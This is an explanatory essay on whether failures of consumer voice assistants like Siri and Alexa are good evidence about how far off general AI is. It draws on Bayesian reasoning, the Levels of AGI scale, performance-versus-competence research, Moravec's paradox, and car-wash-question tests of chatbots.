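# Whether today's AI assistants are evidence about the capabilities of future general systems

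## The question, and how assistants are built

A digital assistant, such as Apple's Siri, Amazon's Alexa or OpenAI's ChatGPT, is a consumer product that answers requests by voice or in text. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a much broader idea, and researchers dispute its definition. *Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), the Google DeepMind paper behind the "Levels of AGI" scale, describes it as an AI system at least as capable as a human at most tasks. Many people judge how close AGI is by the assistants they use, and it is not obvious how much they can learn this way.

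The pessimistic argument is that Siri cannot follow a simple request, so machines that match people in every area must be far off. Science Friday's *Are Digital Assistants Smart Enough to Do Their Jobs?* (2016), a radio segment, gave a typical case: a user asks Siri the time of an appointment on Sunday, and Siri offers a web search. Worth's *Me Tarzan You Alexa*, an article published after Amazon launched its Echo speaker in 2014, called the technology primitive and quoted Adam Cheyer, a co-founder of Siri, as saying, "These systems will not be human anytime soon." Cheyer's forecast was only about "these systems", but the everyday version of the argument applies it to AI as a whole.

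The optimistic argument is that general AI must be near because a chatbot can draft a decent letter or repair a spreadsheet formula in seconds. Morris and colleagues discuss a stronger claim, by Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig, that the leading language models of mid-2023, including GPT-4, were already AGIs because they could discuss a wide range of topics, carry out many kinds of task, work in several languages and learn a new task from a few examples. The weaker, everyday claim that general AI will soon follow risks the first-step fallacy, the assumption that an early success lies on a continuous path to the final goal.

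### Product, technique and frontier

Both arguments treat the product, the technique and the frontier as one thing. The product is the app or speaker a company ships, including its interface, permissions and limit on computing time. The technique is the method the product uses. The frontier is the set of the most capable AI models at a given date, which may be in another company's product or in none. A company can also replace the technique and keep the product's name, as Apple did when it changed the model behind Siri in 2026.

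Products often perform below what their underlying techniques can achieve. Morris and colleagues, for example, rate the image generator DALL-E 2 "Expert" because its pictures are better than most people can draw, but they think it may be only "Competent" in practice because most users could not write the prompts that bring out its best work. Voice assistants are held back by engineering constraints. In *Just ASK*, Amazon's account of the architecture that lets outside developers extend Alexa, Kumar, Tucker and colleagues (2017) explain that developers needed to test changes quickly, so the language models had to train in minutes rather than hours, which made them somewhat less accurate. According to Apple's *Hey Siri*, the software that detects the wake phrase on the Apple Watch gets about 5% of the rather limited computing power available while the screen is coming on. A missed "Hey Siri"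 on a watch is therefore poor evidence about what speech recognition can do, let alone AI in general.

### Narrow and general

A narrow system is built or trained for a fixed set of tasks, such as setting timers or playing chess. A general system can do most intellectual tasks that people do, including tasks nobody built it for. Morris and colleagues draw nearly the same distinction between narrow systems, which handle a "clearly scoped task or set of tasks", and general systems, which handle a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. They also rate both kinds of system on five levels of performance, plus a level zero for software that is not AI.

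| Level | Performance threshold | Narrow examples (2023) | General examples (2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, No AI | none | calculator software | Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do the work |
| 1, Emerging | equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | simple rule-based systems | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2, Competent | at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa, Google Assistant | none |
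| 3, Expert | at least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | none |
| 4, Virtuoso | at least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | none |
| 5, Superhuman | better than all humans | AlphaFold, Stockfish | none |

Morris and colleagues rate a general system by the minimum level it reaches on most tasks, not by its best results. In September 2023 they judged language models Competent at short essays and simple coding but only Emerging at most other tasks, including mathematics and factual accuracy, so the overall rating was Emerging.

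Siri therefore stands one level above ChatGPT in the table, but its rating covers only a short list of chores, while ChatGPT's covers nearly everything a person might type. Anyone who judged the state of AI that autumn by talking to Siri was judging it by a narrow system, when the systems relevant to AGI were those in the table's general column.

The ratings are approximate and describe the systems of 2023. Morris and colleagues offer no benchmark for generality and decline to specify what share of tasks a system must pass. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), which builds on their scale, argues that existing tests do not cover the full breadth of human cognition and lack robust comparisons with people. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), propose five grades of generality for AI agents. According to a comparison of the two schemes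 in *Defining AI Agents* (2026), they fault Morris and colleagues for making generality a yes-or-no property, and they grade an agent by the number and variety of tasks it masters.

That objection matters for Alexa, which by November 2017 had over 25,000 "skills", the add-ons that outside developers write for it. That makes Alexa broad if we simply count tasks. *Generative AI vs. AGI* (2023) suggests a better test, which is whether a person has to reprogram or reconfigure the system when the context or task changes slightly, as is typically the case with narrow systems. Applying this test requires looking at what happens inside an assistant between the request and the reply.

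### A request inside a classic voice assistant

A user might say "wake me an hour before my first meeting" to an assistant of the kind that Amazon, Apple and Google sold through the 2010s.

The first step is detecting the wake phrase. Apple describes a very small speech recognizer that runs all the time and checks only for the words "Hey Siri". Software converts the microphone's 16,000 samples a second into frames of about a hundredth of a second. It feeds roughly twenty frames at a time to a small neural network, which assigns probabilities to about twenty classes of sound: the pieces of the wake phrase, silence, and all other speech. When the right sounds occur in the right order, a score based on these probabilities passes a threshold. On the iPhone, a larger network then repeats the check, and Apple's servers check once more, so that the phone goes back to sleep if the speaker said something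 similar, such as "Hey Seriously". In the design Apple describes, the main speech recognition and the interpretation of language also run on the servers.

Next, a speech recognizer turns the audio into text. Kumar and colleagues describe Alexa's recognizer for skills as combining a grammar specific to the skill with a general statistical model of which words tend to follow which. Errors in the text carry into every later step. *Feedback-Based Self-Learning in Large-Scale Conversational AI Agents* (Ponnusamy, Ghias and colleagues, 2019), a paper from the Alexa team, gives the example of a request for the band Imagine Dragons transcribed as "play maj and dragons".

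The text then goes to the language-understanding component. *A Scalable Neural Shortlisting-Reranking Approach for Large-Scale Domain Classification* (2018) describes the established method, in which the software first assigns the text to a domain, such as music or weather. It then picks an intent, which is an action the user may want within that domain, and labels the words that fill the intent's slots, which are the blanks the action needs filled. FitzGerald, Hench and colleagues (2022) give the example "what is the temperature in new york" in *MASSIVE*, a collection of assistant requests that Amazon released for research. The intent is a weather query, and "temperature" and "new york" each fill a slot. The collection contains a million requests in 51 languages and uses 60 intents and 55 kinds of slot. *Evaluating Byte and Wordpiece Level Models for Massively Multilingual Semantic Parsing*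 (2022) prints a Spanish request from the same collection with the intent "set alarm", a time slot holding "nine in the morning" and a date slot holding "Friday".

The steps after that are ordinary programming. Kumar and colleagues compare the intent to a function and the slots to its parameters. For a horoscope skill, the developer declares one intent, GetHoroscope, with a slot for the star sign and a slot for the date. The developer also supplies a few sample sentences and writes the code that looks up the horoscope. Alexa's software is guaranteed to recognize the sample sentences, and it uses a statistical model to interpret other wordings. The developer's code returns a line of text, which a speech synthesizer reads aloud.

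The alarm request gets past the wake phrase and, with luck, the speech recognizer, but it fails when the software matches it to an intent. The best match is presumably "set alarm", which needs a clock time, and the request contains only a description from which someone with access to the calendar could work out a time. The calendar belongs to another domain with its own intents, and the software picks one intent for each request. So the assistant might ask "For what time?", since Alexa's toolkit includes ready-made questions for empty slots. It might also pick out "an hour" and set an alarm for sixty minutes from now, read out tomorrow's first meeting, or offer a web search. *Use the New Fallback Intent to Respond Gracefully to Unexpected Customer Requests* (Jeffress, 2018), a post on Amazon's developer blog, explains that within a skill, Alexa matches everything the customer says against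 that skill's intents. Amazon handled requests that fit none of them by adding another intent as a fallback.

This is a common kind of request. In *Semantic Parsing for Task Oriented Dialog using Hierarchical Representations*, a 2018 study at Facebook, Gupta, Shah and colleagues asked crowdworkers to write requests they would make of an assistant for navigation and events. About 30% of the requests did not fit the usual scheme of one intent with flat slots. Their example is "Driving directions to the Eagles game", where the assistant must find out where the game is before it can give directions. The alarm request also requires the assistant to answer another question first, and then to do a subtraction.

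Engineers can repair this by writing an intent for waking people before meetings, with sample sentences and a function behind it, but that intent would not cover a request to be woken an hour before a flight. Gupta and colleagues offer a more general repair. They allow one intent to fill a slot in another, so the software can find the game, extract its location and pass that to the navigation function. Nearly all the structures in their data fit this scheme, but annotators still marked about 9% of the requests as unsupported. In a sample of 120 of those, only four were unsupported because of the nested structure. The other 116 fell outside the available labels or the instructions for applying them. Nesting lets an assistant combine the tasks it already supports but does not add new ones.

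### What use teaches a voice assistant

Alexa did learn from its millions of users, which might be expected to close such gaps over time. The system that Ponnusamy and colleagues built learns from customers' habit of rephrasing failed requests. They took three months of anonymized logs from millions of customers and split them into sessions in which consecutive requests were no more than 45 seconds apart. They replaced each request with its interpretation (domain, intent and slots) and counted how often customers moved from one interpretation to another. Every session ends in success or failure, and the software infers failure from signs such as a "stop" or an apology from Alexa followed by silence.

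These counts give a Markov chain, a model in which the probability of the next step depends only on the present one. Suppose customers who start at interpretation *s* sometimes arrive at interpretation *t*. The system considers *t* as a replacement for *s* when

P(success | *t*) × Σₙ Pₙ(*s* → *t*) > P(success | *s*)

where Pₙ(*s* → *t*) is the probability of getting from *s* to *t* in exactly *n* steps and the sum runs over every number of steps. In words, the route through *t* has to work out better than staying put. Among the candidates the system chooses the one with the highest value, and from then on the software silently swaps the failing wording for the working one before the language-understanding component receives it. In live tests the method cut defects by more than 30% on the requests it rewrote, with nearly twelve improvements for each change for the worse.

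That gain is real but limited, because a rewrite is useful only if Alexa's existing components can act on it. The method therefore steers customers toward things the assistant could already do. No wording of the alarm request works, so the logs contain no successful version to learn from. The nearest success would be people who gave up, checked their calendars and said "wake me at seven", and a rewrite to that would be wrong on any day when the first meeting was at a different time. Amazon's staff could notice the demand in the same logs and write a new intent, but the assistant can't add a new kind of task without them. Even that work is slow at scale. *A Scalable Neural Shortlisting-Reranking Approach for Large-Scale Domain Classification* notes that moving the boundaries between domains, intents and slots means relabelling the underlying data, which takes a great deal of money and time.

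### The same request inside a chatbot

ChatGPT and its competitors rest on a large language model, a neural network with billions of adjustable numbers, or weights. Developers train it in two broad stages. They first run it over an enormous body of text split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each point the network outputs a probability for every possible next token, and the training procedure adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Nobody has to label this text with intents. In the second stage, developers tune the network to follow instructions by training it on example requests with good answers and reinforcing outputs that human raters or automatic checks score well. For current models, this stage usually includes training in tool use.

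A tool is a function that the model can call by producing text in an agreed format. The model only outputs tokens, so software called a harness feeds it text, runs its tools and returns the results. When someone says "wake me an hour before my first meeting", the harness assembles one long text containing the developer's standing instructions, the date and time, the conversation so far and the new request. (If the user spoke, a speech recognizer has transcribed the words or the model takes the audio directly.) The text also describes each available tool in a sentence or two and lists its parameters. Suppose one tool returns the calendar entries for a given day and another sets an alarm for a given time.

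The model generates its output one token at a time, and each token becomes part of the input for the next. A capable model will first produce a call to the calendar tool with tomorrow's date. The harness recognizes the format, runs the calendar function and adds the result to the text. Suppose the calendar lists an all-day birthday, a team meeting at 9:30 and a dentist's appointment at two. The model continues from this longer text. It may generate intermediate steps that exclude the birthday because it isn't a meeting, identify 9:30 as the earliest start, and subtract an hour to get 8:30. It then produces a call to the alarm tool with 8:30 as the parameter. The harness sets the alarm and adds a confirmation to the text, and the model generates a sentence telling the user when the alarm will ring.

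Programmers wrote the calendar and alarm functions here, as they did for the voice assistant, and the code for each function could be identical in the two systems. But no one foresaw an alarm that depends on a meeting, and no code joins the functions. The model combined them when the request arrived, using the request and a short description of each function.

The model can also get this wrong. It may mistake the all-day birthday for a meeting that starts at midnight and set the alarm for eleven at night. It may mishandle a time zone, or report that the alarm is set without having produced the call to set it. If the company has not connected a calendar, even the best model can only ask when the meeting is, which is a failure of the product rather than the technique.

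A conversation normally leaves the model's weights unchanged, so the model learns little from it that lasts, although a company may train later versions on what people typed. But many new tasks need no change to the weights. A user can explain an unfamiliar card game, or a private system for filing receipts, and the explanation becomes part of the text the model works from.

### Why "narrow" fits one design and not the other

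We can apply the test from *Generative AI vs. AGI* by changing the request slightly, to "wake me an hour before my first meeting, but two hours before if it is across town." Before the voice assistant can handle this, a programmer must decide what "across town" means, find the data and write another function. The chatbot can attempt the new request without anyone rebuilding anything, though the result may be less reliable and depends on whether the calendar gives addresses.

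The voice assistant is narrow because of its list of intents, which has little to do with how good its neural networks are. Kumar and colleagues explain that because machine learning was moving fast, they fixed a simple interface of intents and slots, behind which Amazon could install models of any complexity without disturbing the developers' code. This sensible choice meant that Alexa's networks could improve every year, but customers would notice the improvement as fewer misheard song requests. Even with a frontier model behind the same interface, the product would still be narrow if the model could only pick from the list.

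"Narrow" describes a language model's initial training task, predicting the next token, but it poorly describes the resulting model. The same network handles letters, tax questions, computer code and alarms, though no developer listed these tasks in advance. Whether the model should be called "general" is a separate question. Morris and colleagues replied to Agüera y Arcas and Norvig that breadth has to come with performance, and that a model which writes code or does mathematics without being reliably correct is not yet good enough across its range. Their objection is about how well the model does its tasks, whereas the objection to the voice assistant is that it can't do tasks its developers didn't list. It leaves open how quickly the model's reliability will improve.

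## When a weak assistant counts as evidence

A voice assistant that cannot set an alarm for an hour before the first meeting has no intent, or predefined request type, that covers the command. Someone who concludes from this failure that general AI must be decades away is using one observation to judge a hypothesis about the future. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability given new evidence, shows how much the failure should change their estimate.

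Let G be the hypothesis that general systems arrive within ten years, and W the observation that a popular assistant is weak. Then

P(G | W) = P(W | G) × P(G) / [P(W | G) × P(G) + P(W | not G) × P(not G)]

where P(W | G) is the probability of seeing a weak assistant if G is true. The numbers that follow are invented to show the arithmetic and are not estimates. Suppose a person starts out 30% confident in G. Even if general systems are less than ten years away, a weak assistant today is very likely, say 0.90, because companies sell cheap and cautious products and because ten years leaves a lot of time for improvement. If general systems are further off, a weak assistant is slightly likelier still, say 0.97. The calculation is then 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.679), or about 0.285, so the person's confidence should fall from 30% to 28.5%.

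The fall is small because the two likelihoods are close. The likelihood ratio is 0.90 / 0.97, or about 0.93, and a ratio of 1 would change nothing. We would expect Siri's failures if general AI were far away, but we would expect nearly as many if it were close. The everyday argument is persuasive because it relies only on the first likelihood, 0.97.

The probability of a strong assistant is the remainder in each case, 0.10 against 0.03. That is a ratio of 3.3, so seeing one raises confidence to about 59%. This large increase does not create a bias toward optimism, because strong assistants are rare on these assumptions. The person expects a weak one with probability 94.9% and a strong one with probability 5.1%, and the average of 28.5% and 59%, weighted by those chances, is the original 30%. The average must match the starting confidence, since anyone who expected the evidence to change their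 confidence on average should have changed it already. The increase to 59% also applies only to someone who did not yet know about the strong assistant. A person who settled on 30% knowing that chatbots can draft letters has already counted that fact, and watching one draft another letter is no reason to become more confident.

A failure by a frontier model can be much stronger evidence, provided the testers gave the model the prompting, tools and computing time it needed to perform at its best. If such a model had a 30% chance of failing a demanding test when general systems are less than ten years away, and an 80% chance when they are not, a failure would cut confidence that they are less than ten years away from 30% to about 14%.

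| Observation (illustrative numbers) | Probability if general systems arrive within ten years | Probability if they do not | Likelihood ratio | Confidence afterwards, starting from 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak assistant | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 28.5% |
| Strong assistant | 0.10 | 0.03 | 3.3 | 59% |
| Frontier model fails a well-run test | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.375 | 14% |
| Frontier model passes it | 0.7 | 0.2 | 3.5 | 60% |

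Matching that one failure as evidence would take about thirteen independent weak assistants. Siri, Alexa and Google Assistant were not independent in this sense. They all worked from lists of intents, so their failures are close to one observation repeated. Similarly, a user who has seen the same speaker fail a hundred times has little more evidence than after the first week.

### Why the product adds little once the frontier is known

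We can derive the assistant's two likelihoods from the frontier model's if we assume that the nearness of general AI affects assistants only through what frontier models can do. We also assume that assistants are weak 99.8% of the time when the frontier model fails the test and 85.8% when it passes. The second figure is high because companies still ship older techniques, ration computing time and withhold permissions. If general systems are near, the chance of a weak assistant is 0.3 × 0.998 + 0.7 × 0.858, which is 0.90. If they are not, it is 0.8 × 0.998 + 0.2 × 0.858, which is 0.97.

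On this picture, the assistant is only indirect evidence about the frontier model. Someone who already knows how the frontier model did learns nothing more about G from the assistant, because a weak assistant is then equally likely whether general systems are near or far. Statisticians call this screening off. The person does still learn about the company's costs, its caution and the age of its software.

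Real products will not fit the assumption exactly. Millions of users make requests that no tester thought of, and some of the resulting failures may also affect the frontier model. Such a failure suggests a test, but most of the evidence comes from running that test on the frontier model. In *AI as Normal Technology*, slides on how AI spreads from invention to use, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan notes a "big gap between models and products". He also warns that evaluating a model does not show whether a product is useful. People can therefore go wrong by judging a model from its product or a product from its model.

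### Performance and competence

Even a frontier model's failure needs interpreting. Cognitive scientists distinguish performance, what a system does on a given occasion, from competence, its underlying knowledge or capacity. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) applies the distinction to machines and explains it with babies, who drop their favourite toys as if they didn't know that things fall. But when babies watch a puppet show, they stare longer at an object that floats without support than at one resting on a surface. They understand support well enough, and drop things because they control their hands poorly.

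In *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2026) define performance and competence without presupposing human-style knowledge. Performance is how closely a system's behaviour meets a standard of success on a task, and competence is its computational capacity to meet that standard under fair conditions. A student who cheats performs well without competence, and a competent student may fail because of nerves. They complain that researchers who study language models infer incompetence from failure but do not infer competence from success, although both inferences can be wrong. They describe three kinds of auxiliary cause that can make a competent model fail.

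A test can hide a model's ability by demanding something extra. To find out whether a model is sensitive to English grammar, a researcher can ask it which sentence is better, "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied", or compare the probabilities the model assigns to the two sentences. Jennifer Hu and Michael Frank found that comparing probabilities often gives better results, because the question also requires the model to make explicit judgments about language. Unequal preparation can hide ability too. In one study, people beat language models on sentences with clauses nested inside clauses, but only the people had received instructions, practice and feedback. When Andrew Lampinen put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than the people had faced.

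It is not always clear which demands are extra. Language models did well on letter puzzles of the form "ABC becomes ABE, so what does MNO become?", but did worse when Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell shuffled the alphabet. Lewis and Mitchell concluded that the models lack a general ability to reason by analogy. The researchers who reported the original success replied that the shuffled version requires counting positions, which the models do badly without a tool. That reply may defend the claim about analogies, but it is a weaker defense of a claim about general systems, because a general system has to be able to count, with or without tools.

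The second cause is too little computation. Millière and Rathkopf compare a model that must answer at once to a student doing a problem in their head, and a model that may write out intermediate steps to a student with pen and paper. They demonstrate the effect with an experimental model that can repeat an internal processing step as often as the researcher chooses. They give it a sentence about someone who made lamps by putting glow sticks in jars and had to buy larger jars because something was too big. After a few repetitions, the model favours "jars" as the thing that was too big, but after more it settles on the correct answer, "glow sticks". A consumer assistant that answers quickly, using little computation, may fail in the same way on a question its model could get right with more.

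The third cause is mechanistic interference inside the network. Neel Nanda and colleagues trained a small network on modular addition, the arithmetic used on a clock face, and found that it had developed a general method while still getting new sums wrong. The answers it had memorized earlier interfered with that method until further training removed them.

### The danger of excusing every failure

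A model's defenders could use these explanations to excuse any failure. Millière and Rathkopf consider the objection that "interference" is a charitable name for a fragile ability. They answer that researchers can sometimes isolate the part of the network that does the task properly from the part that disrupts it. This gives researchers a way to check the excuse, but an imperfect one, because Millière and Rathkopf acknowledge that researchers can also find a circuit that contributes little to what the network does. Someone who has only the app cannot make this check.

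Bayes' theorem also limits how far a failure can be excused. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that we are 50% confident that a model has some competence. A model without it fails the test 90% of the time, and auxiliary causes make a model with it fail 50% of the time. A failure then lowers our confidence to about 36%. If the testers remove most of the auxiliary causes, so that a competent model fails only 5% of the time, a failure lowers our confidence to about 5%. If a competent model would fail just as often as an incompetent one, the two would also pass equally often, so the model's successes would not be evidence of competence either.

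Firestone gives examples of failures that persist under fair testing. Chimpanzees raised among English speakers don't learn to speak, which might only mean that they have the wrong vocal tract. So researchers raised a chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, among people and taught him American Sign Language. He learned some words and short phrases but never its grammar, which greatly strengthened the case that chimpanzees lack the competence for language.

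Firestone's example for machines is the judgment that two shapes are the same. Researchers trained nine image-recognition networks to make it, and all of them stayed at or near chance. On one problem that people learn from six examples, the best network did not do significantly better than chance after a million. Firestone considers several superficial explanations for this gap and rejects them. The researchers had ruled out blurry vision, and the networks and the people chose between the same two answers. Ducklings, pigeons and insects can complete similar tasks, so the task was not tailored to humans. He concludes that the difference between the networks and people is probably deep.

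But he draws this conclusion only about networks of that design, and the researchers who ran the test suggested what a better design would need. A failure can show beyond reasonable doubt that one kind of machine lacks an ability without showing whether engineers will still be using that kind of machine in three years. Anyone who concludes from the failure that general AI is far off also has to argue that the machine's successors will share the limitation.

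### Moravec's paradox

People usually choose examples of machine stupidity by asking what would be stupid in a person. An adult who could not set an alarm before a meeting, or work out whether to walk or drive to a car wash, would probably be unable to do much else. Moravec's paradox is a reason to doubt that the same is true of machines. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that it is "comparatively easy to make computers exhibit adult level performance on intelligence tests" and very hard to give them a one-year-old's perception and mobility. His explanation was that evolution has had a vast stretch of time to perfect seeing and moving, so they feel effortless to us, while abstract thought evolved recently and feels hard because we are bad at it.

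*Foundations of Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems* (2021), a workshop report, summarizes five fallacies about AI listed by Melanie Mitchell. One is the corresponding error of assuming that what feels hard or easy to us is hard or easy in itself, which makes chess look difficult for a computer and common sense look simple. Calculators are a familiar counterexample. They are better at arithmetic than any person and can do nothing else, yet no one treats their inability to hold a conversation as evidence about AI.

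In *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, an early 2026 essay in AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan argues that the paradox is folklore and that no one has ever tested it. He says a test would need a fair sample of all tasks, but researchers look only at the interesting ones. They ignore the many tasks that are easy for both people and computers, such as tic-tac-toe, and those that are hard for both, such as predicting stock prices. The remaining tasks are the ones on which people and machines differ, so among them human and machine difficulty are bound to look like opposites. He also points out that computer vision was a standard example of a hard problem for machines until deep learning produced a breakthrough around 2012.

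Several recent experiments bear on the dispute, although none samples all tasks. *Investigating Human–AI Discrepancies via Multiple-Solution Problems* (Wang, Insulla and Montanari, 2026) compared people with three models, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, on 100 puzzles of five types. It measured difficulty by how long people took and how much text the models generated while reasoning. Within a type, puzzles that were harder for people tended to be harder for the models too, with correlations between 0.59 and 0.72. Across all 100 puzzles, the relation reversed, with correlations between −0.51 and −0.32. Making 24 from four given numbers was the hardest type of puzzle for people and the easiest for every model. Finding the shortest path through a maze was the hardest type for the models but easier than average for people.

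So a person who sees a model struggle with a small maze can sensibly predict that it will struggle more with a large one, but not that it will struggle with arithmetic. The everyday argument is like the second prediction, since it goes from one kind of task to all the others. The result is limited because time and generated text are different measures, and because the puzzles were simple enough for both people and models to solve reliably.

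Other tests show the same unevenness. In *Artificial Effort* (2026), 23 language models averaged 100% on addition, traditionally a demanding task in economics experiments, but were weak at visual search tasks such as counting zeros, which are less demanding for people. *CogToM* (2026), which tests reasoning about what other people perceive and think, found that models and human experts mostly struggled with the same tasks. But on some questions about perception, the experts agreed completely and the models averaged below 30%.

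Two further studies support Narayanan's doubt about a general reversal. *LEVANTE-bench* (2026) gave children's cognitive tasks to models that take both images and text, and found that tasks harder for people also tended to be harder for the models, with mental rotation a marked exception. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) tested AI agents on long computer tasks. Of the tasks that would take a person more than two hours, 76.3% were also hard for the agents. But of those that would take a person less than half an hour, only 11.1% were easy for the agents and 44.4% were hard.

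The evidence therefore supports a weaker claim than Moravec's. How hard a task is for people is an unreliable guide to how hard it is for machines, especially when people find the task easy, and the everyday argument takes its examples from these easy tasks. Even a machine that does well at much harder things is fairly likely to fail such a task, which pushes the likelihood ratio toward 1.

People do not seem to make this allowance. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025), participants saw how a person or a language model did on one task and guessed how they would do on another. They guessed well for people but poorly for language models. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that people expect an AI's different abilities to rise and fall together, even after seeing evidence to the contrary. Someone with that expectation would take one failed alarm as evidence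 of the assistant's general ability.

*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) complicates this account. In the experiment, 577 American adults saw a tool make one, three or five mistakes in ten attempts at drawing diagrams, then bid for the chance to use it, with a 50-cent reward if it succeeded. More mistakes lowered the average bid, from 27 cents to 24 to 21. The researchers expected mistakes on the simplest diagrams to lower bids more than mistakes on the most complex ones, but the averages were 23 and 25 cents, a difference that was not statistically significant. However, deciding whether to use a tool for the next diagram is a much narrower judgment than forecasting the future of AI, and the paper cites two earlier studies in which errors on easy tasks lowered people's estimates of a system's accuracy more than errors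 on hard tasks did.

### Judging distance by present stupidity

Experts have made the everyday argument too. In 2017 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, listed the reasons that heads of AI laboratories and other researchers gave in popular articles for thinking general AI was decades away. They did not know how to build it with current tools. They knew how much work even modest results took. And they worked with AI systems every day and saw how stupid the systems still were and how little common sense they had.

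Yudkowsky objected that researchers would have these experiences whether general AI was fifty years away or two, so the likelihood ratio, in the terms used above, is close to 1. He cited flight and nuclear fission, where people who were about to succeed had thought success was decades off. A commenter on his essay compared this to rolling a twenty-sided die until it shows a 1. Before every roll, including the last, the expected wait is twenty rolls, so it can be reasonable to think success is far off even just before it happens.

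Yudkowsky also argued that progress depends on the people who know the most, while everyone else judges by what they know themselves. This is a bigger problem for a Siri user than for the average researcher. People who judge by how hard things are now also forget that tools improve. He guessed that one graduate student could do in a week anything the whole field could do with neural networks about five years earlier. At a conference where well-known researchers had agreed that general AI was very far off, he asked them to name the least impressive feat they were confident no one would achieve within two years. After a silence, two of them gave tentative answers, one about Winograd schemas, a test of common sense in reading. He concluded that most confident claims about how far off general AI was did not come from any model of how the field would progress.

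One commenter thought AI was probably further away than Yudkowsky did. The commenter granted that a secret laboratory might be far ahead of published research, but objected that arguing from this possibility was not a probabilistic way to think, because absence of evidence is still weak evidence of absence. The commenter found new research papers disappointing about as often as impressive, which would be surprising if hidden work were far more advanced.

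The reply is correct about the direction of the evidence, and Yudkowsky is mostly correct about its size. If general systems are coming soon, signs of them are at least slightly more likely to be visible now, so the absence of those signs is some evidence against their arriving soon. In the first example, it made a difference of one and a half percentage points. The strength of the evidence also depends on the period the forecast covers. If the best models fail at ordinary tasks, that is strong evidence against general AI arriving next month, because there is little time left to improve them, but much weaker evidence against it arriving in the next ten years.

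AI assistants became fluent in conversation before they were competent at most tasks, so at least one impressive sign can appear before a system that can do most of the intellectual work people do. This weakens Yudkowsky's argument, because he suggested that by the time an AI seemed really smart in conversation, it would already be a general AI. A later commenter asked whether ChatGPT, which seemed smart in conversation, was therefore one. Morris and colleagues counted it as an early form of AGI in 2023, but only at their Emerging level, and they rated no general system Competent.

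He did see that impressive signs can mislead. We are unsure how much intelligence different tasks require, so the tasks machines master first will tend to be those whose difficulty we most overestimated. Deep Blue's 1997 win over Garry Kasparov taught people a little about progress toward general AI, but much more about chess. The same selection effect applies to a chatbot's most impressive abilities, which is a reason to suspect that the strong assistant's ratio of 3.3 is too high.

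### What an informative failure needs

A failure warrants likelihoods like 0.3 and 0.8 only if systems close to general ability usually pass the test and systems far from it usually fail. Most of the failures people complain about don't come close to meeting this condition. A trick question may fool a model that could do a lawyer's research, and a voice assistant would fail at a request its developers never programmed it to handle, however capable the best models were.

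The test should therefore use one of the best models of its date, with the tools and computing time the task needs. For the alarm request, this means connecting the calendar, telling the model the time zone and letting it work through the appointments before it answers. Testers should also try many wordings and repeat each one, since a single wrong answer may be bad luck. Any comparison with people should give both the same instructions and practice.

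The task matters as much as the procedure. It should require an ability that any general system would need, such as learning an unfamiliar job from its instructions or detecting its own mistakes over a long piece of work. A task doesn't meet this standard just because people find it easy or because the assistant's result is embarrassing.

Writing down the two probabilities before running the test also helps, because it makes it harder to change the standard after seeing the result. Someone who would have dismissed a success as mere pattern matching can't reasonably treat a failure as decisive, and someone who would have counted a success as evidence of future capability has to count a failure as evidence against it.

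Even if a current model's failure meets all these conditions, it is evidence about the next ten years only to the extent that there is reason to expect it to last. One reason might be a known limit of the design, as with the networks that could not learn "same", if there is also reason to think developers will keep that design. Another might be that successive models have failed in the same way while improving at everything else. If a frontier model with a working calendar still set the alarm for the wrong time after several such generations, that would be much stronger evidence than anything Siri did in 2016.

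## Controlled tests of simple mistakes

On 15 February 2026 a Mastodon user told four chatbots that he wanted to wash his car and that the car wash was 50 metres away, then asked whether he should walk or drive. Perplexity, ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral all told him to walk, as Jo recounts in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026). The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be at the car wash. The post drew 943 comments on the discussion site Hacker News, and researchers soon built experiments around the question.

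In *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, Wunderlich tested the car wash question for Opper, a company that sells access to many models through one gateway. Each model had to choose "drive" or "walk" and give its reasoning, with no other instructions. On the first run, 11 models were right. When Wunderlich repeated the question ten times per model, only five were right every time, 15 sometimes and 33 never. Perplexity's Sonar chose driving on the first run, arguing that walking burns calories and that producing food uses energy. It made the same argument in all ten later runs but chose walking.

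Opper also had another firm put the question to 10,000 people, and 71.5% said drive, about the same as GPT-5's seven out of ten. Some of those who answered wrong may have clicked without reading carefully. Even so, people get this question wrong fairly often when they answer fast, so a wrong answer alone can't show a lack of general intelligence.

### How the prompt changes the answer

Jo took up the question after InterviewMate, an interview-coaching program, answered "drive" when the chatbots said "walk". The program's instructions to its model had several layers, which Jo tested separately on Claude Sonnet 4.5, using a distance of 100 metres. One layer was STAR, a framework for answering interview questions that makes the model write the Situation, Task, Action and Result in that order. Another was a profile of the user, Sarah, who was at home with her Honda Civic parked in the driveway.

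| Model | Instructions | Answered "drive" |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | None | 0 of 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Role of expert adviser | 0 of 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Role and user profile | 6 of 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Role and STAR | 17 of 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Role, STAR and user profile | 19 of 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | All of these plus background notes | 20 of 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Role and STAR | 20 of 20, then 100 of 100 |
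| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | STAR inside the production prompt, first profile | 0 of 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | STAR inside the production prompt, second profile | 6 of 20 |

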